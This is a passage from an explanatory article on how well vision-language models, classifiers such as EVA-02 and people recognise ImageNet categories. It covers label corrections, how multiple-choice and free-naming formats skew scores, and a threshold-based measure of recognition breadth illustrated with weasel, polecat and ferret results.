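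They scored the answers against both the original labels and their own new labels for 31,250 validation images from 625 categories. An image could have several correct labels. The table also includes SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind as CLIP, and EVA-02, an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Accuracy (%) | Full list, original labels | Full list, corrected labels | Free naming, corrected labels |
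|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 52.7 | 62.8 | 70.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 66.7 | 74.4 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 82.4 | 77.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 84.1 | 87.1 | – |
| EVA-02 | 90.1 | 90.0 | – |

Correcting the labels raised GPT-4o's accuracy by six points and left EVA-02's almost unchanged. EVA-02 had learned to predict ImageNet's labels, including some of the wrong ones. On pictures that show one listed object and were originally mislabelled, GPT-4o gave the corrected label 38% of the time and EVA-02 27%. EVA-02 was still ahead overall by nearly eight points.

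Multiple-choice tests can make a model seem to recognise more than it does. On a sample of 625 pictures, GPT-4o chose the original label 99.6% of the time when the three other names were random. About a tenth of the original labels are wrong, so this score doesn't show that it recognised nearly everything. For example, a picture of a seagull mislabelled "albatross" will still get "albatross" if the other options are "teapot", "harp" and "pizza". GPT-4o's score fell to 90.7% when the researchers chose names that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the label, and it was 74.7% with the full list.

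Free naming can make a model look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it contained the category's name, so they marked correct synonyms wrong. Matching answers by meaning fixes many of these cases. Kisel and colleagues tested four models with and without a list of categories, and two did better without the list when answers were matched this way. In 2025, Alessandro Conti and colleagues tested 13 models on ten datasets without giving them any categories, and also found that comparing meanings worked better than comparing words. The models often gave names that were too general, and had particular trouble with closely related categories. The study didn't include ImageNet-1k, so its scores can't go in the same table.

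Even with better matching, the scores measure only how well a model's free answers agree with ImageNet's list of a thousand names, so this isn't a full test of open-world naming. The program has to convert every answer into one of those names. "Seagull" isn't among them, so a model that correctly names a seagull gets no credit. For one picture labelled "lens cap", Qwen3-VL answered "camera lens", which may be a reasonable answer to a slightly different question.

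A model's accuracy also depends on how many pictures it receives at once. When the researchers sent GPT-4o ten pictures from the same category together, it often gave them all the same name, and its accuracy against the original labels rose from 75.8% to 86.0%. LLaVA-OneVision became much less accurate when it received several pictures together. A person who labels pictures one at a time isn't helped or hindered by the others, so a fair comparison would have to present the pictures to people and models in the same way.

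The corrected labels have faults of their own. When the annotators rechecked the difficult pictures on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, they found that the first correction was completely wrong for about half of those with a single label. The study also gives no human accuracy score. The researchers used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, instead of the newer GPT-5 because of technical problems with OpenAI's service, so these figures don't show what the strongest current models can do.

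The models showed some ability to detect when nothing on the list fitted. Against instructions, GPT-4o gave a name outside the list for 5.3% of all the pictures, but for 16.4% of those that showed nothing on the list. A fixed-list classifier can't give a name outside its list. Still, GPT-4o chose a listed name for more than four-fifths of the pictures where no listed name was right.

### Knowing a name and recognising the thing

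A count of the things a model can recognise depends on how reliable it has to be on each. Write $a_k$ for its accuracy on category *k*, and let *t* be the accuracy that we require. Then its breadth is

$$B(t) = \text{number of categories with } a_k \geq t$$

In a real example, Kisel and colleagues tested the models on ImageNet's pictures of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets after an expert had relabelled them. They used the 159 pictures whose new label was one of these four animals. The table gives the share of each animal's pictures that the model named correctly from the full list.

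| | GPT-4o (%) | EVA-02 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weasel | 100 | 100 |
| Mink | 95 | 100 |
| Polecat | 18 | 82 |
| Domestic ferret | 100 | 60 |

If we count an animal as recognised when a model scores at least 90% on it, GPT-4o recognises three of the four animals and EVA-02 only two. If we lower the threshold to 50%, GPT-4o still recognises three, but EVA-02 recognises all four. We also need the polecat score to interpret the ferret score, because ferrets descend from polecats and look very much like them. A model can name every ferret correctly by calling most polecats ferrets. InternVL3.5 got all of the ferrets right and none of the polecats.

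If the standard for recognising something is low, web-trained models almost certainly recognise more kinds of things than any one person. CLIP's training pictures came from searches for 500,000 words and phrases, while most people have everyday names for between one and three thousand kinds of object. Many of the search terms don't name visible things, and a model trained on pictures paired with a word may still not recognise what the word refers to. But even a small fraction of the terms would outnumber a person's everyday names for objects, and the test with cat and dog breeds shows how large the difference in knowledge can be.

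A stricter requirement favours people on the things they know. In the 2020 test by Shankar and colleagues, each of the five trained labellers correctly named at least 97% of the objects in the original ImageNet images. Web-trained models are also accurate on common objects, but findings by Udandarao and colleagues suggest that their accuracy falls steadily as things get rarer. People also have gaps in their knowledge, but they often know where those gaps are. In the breed test, people without examples got 54% of all the pictures right, but 70% of those they answered.

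Comparing a model with everyone together sets a much higher standard. For each category, the relevant accuracy is then that of whoever knows it best:

$$B_{\text{everyone}}(t) = \text{number of categories with } \max_i a_{ik} \geq t$$

where $a_{ik}$ is the accuracy of person *i* on category *k*. A vote among people with similar knowledge doesn't come close to this. In the breed test, the majority vote of five people was only three points more accurate than the average person when they had no examples, because voting can't supply a name that none of them knows. Asking a cat breeder about the cats and a dog-show judge about the dogs would.

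CLIP beat five non-experts on breeds, but it did poorly on species of flower and types of aircraft, where a ResNet-50 with a last layer trained on those categories was more accurate by over ten points. Nobody has tested botanists or plane-spotters on the same pictures. Most of these tests are also limited because people supplied the correct answers. A model that identified the polecats more accurately than the expert who labelled them would be marked wrong wherever its answer differed from the expert's, unless someone checked the animal itself.
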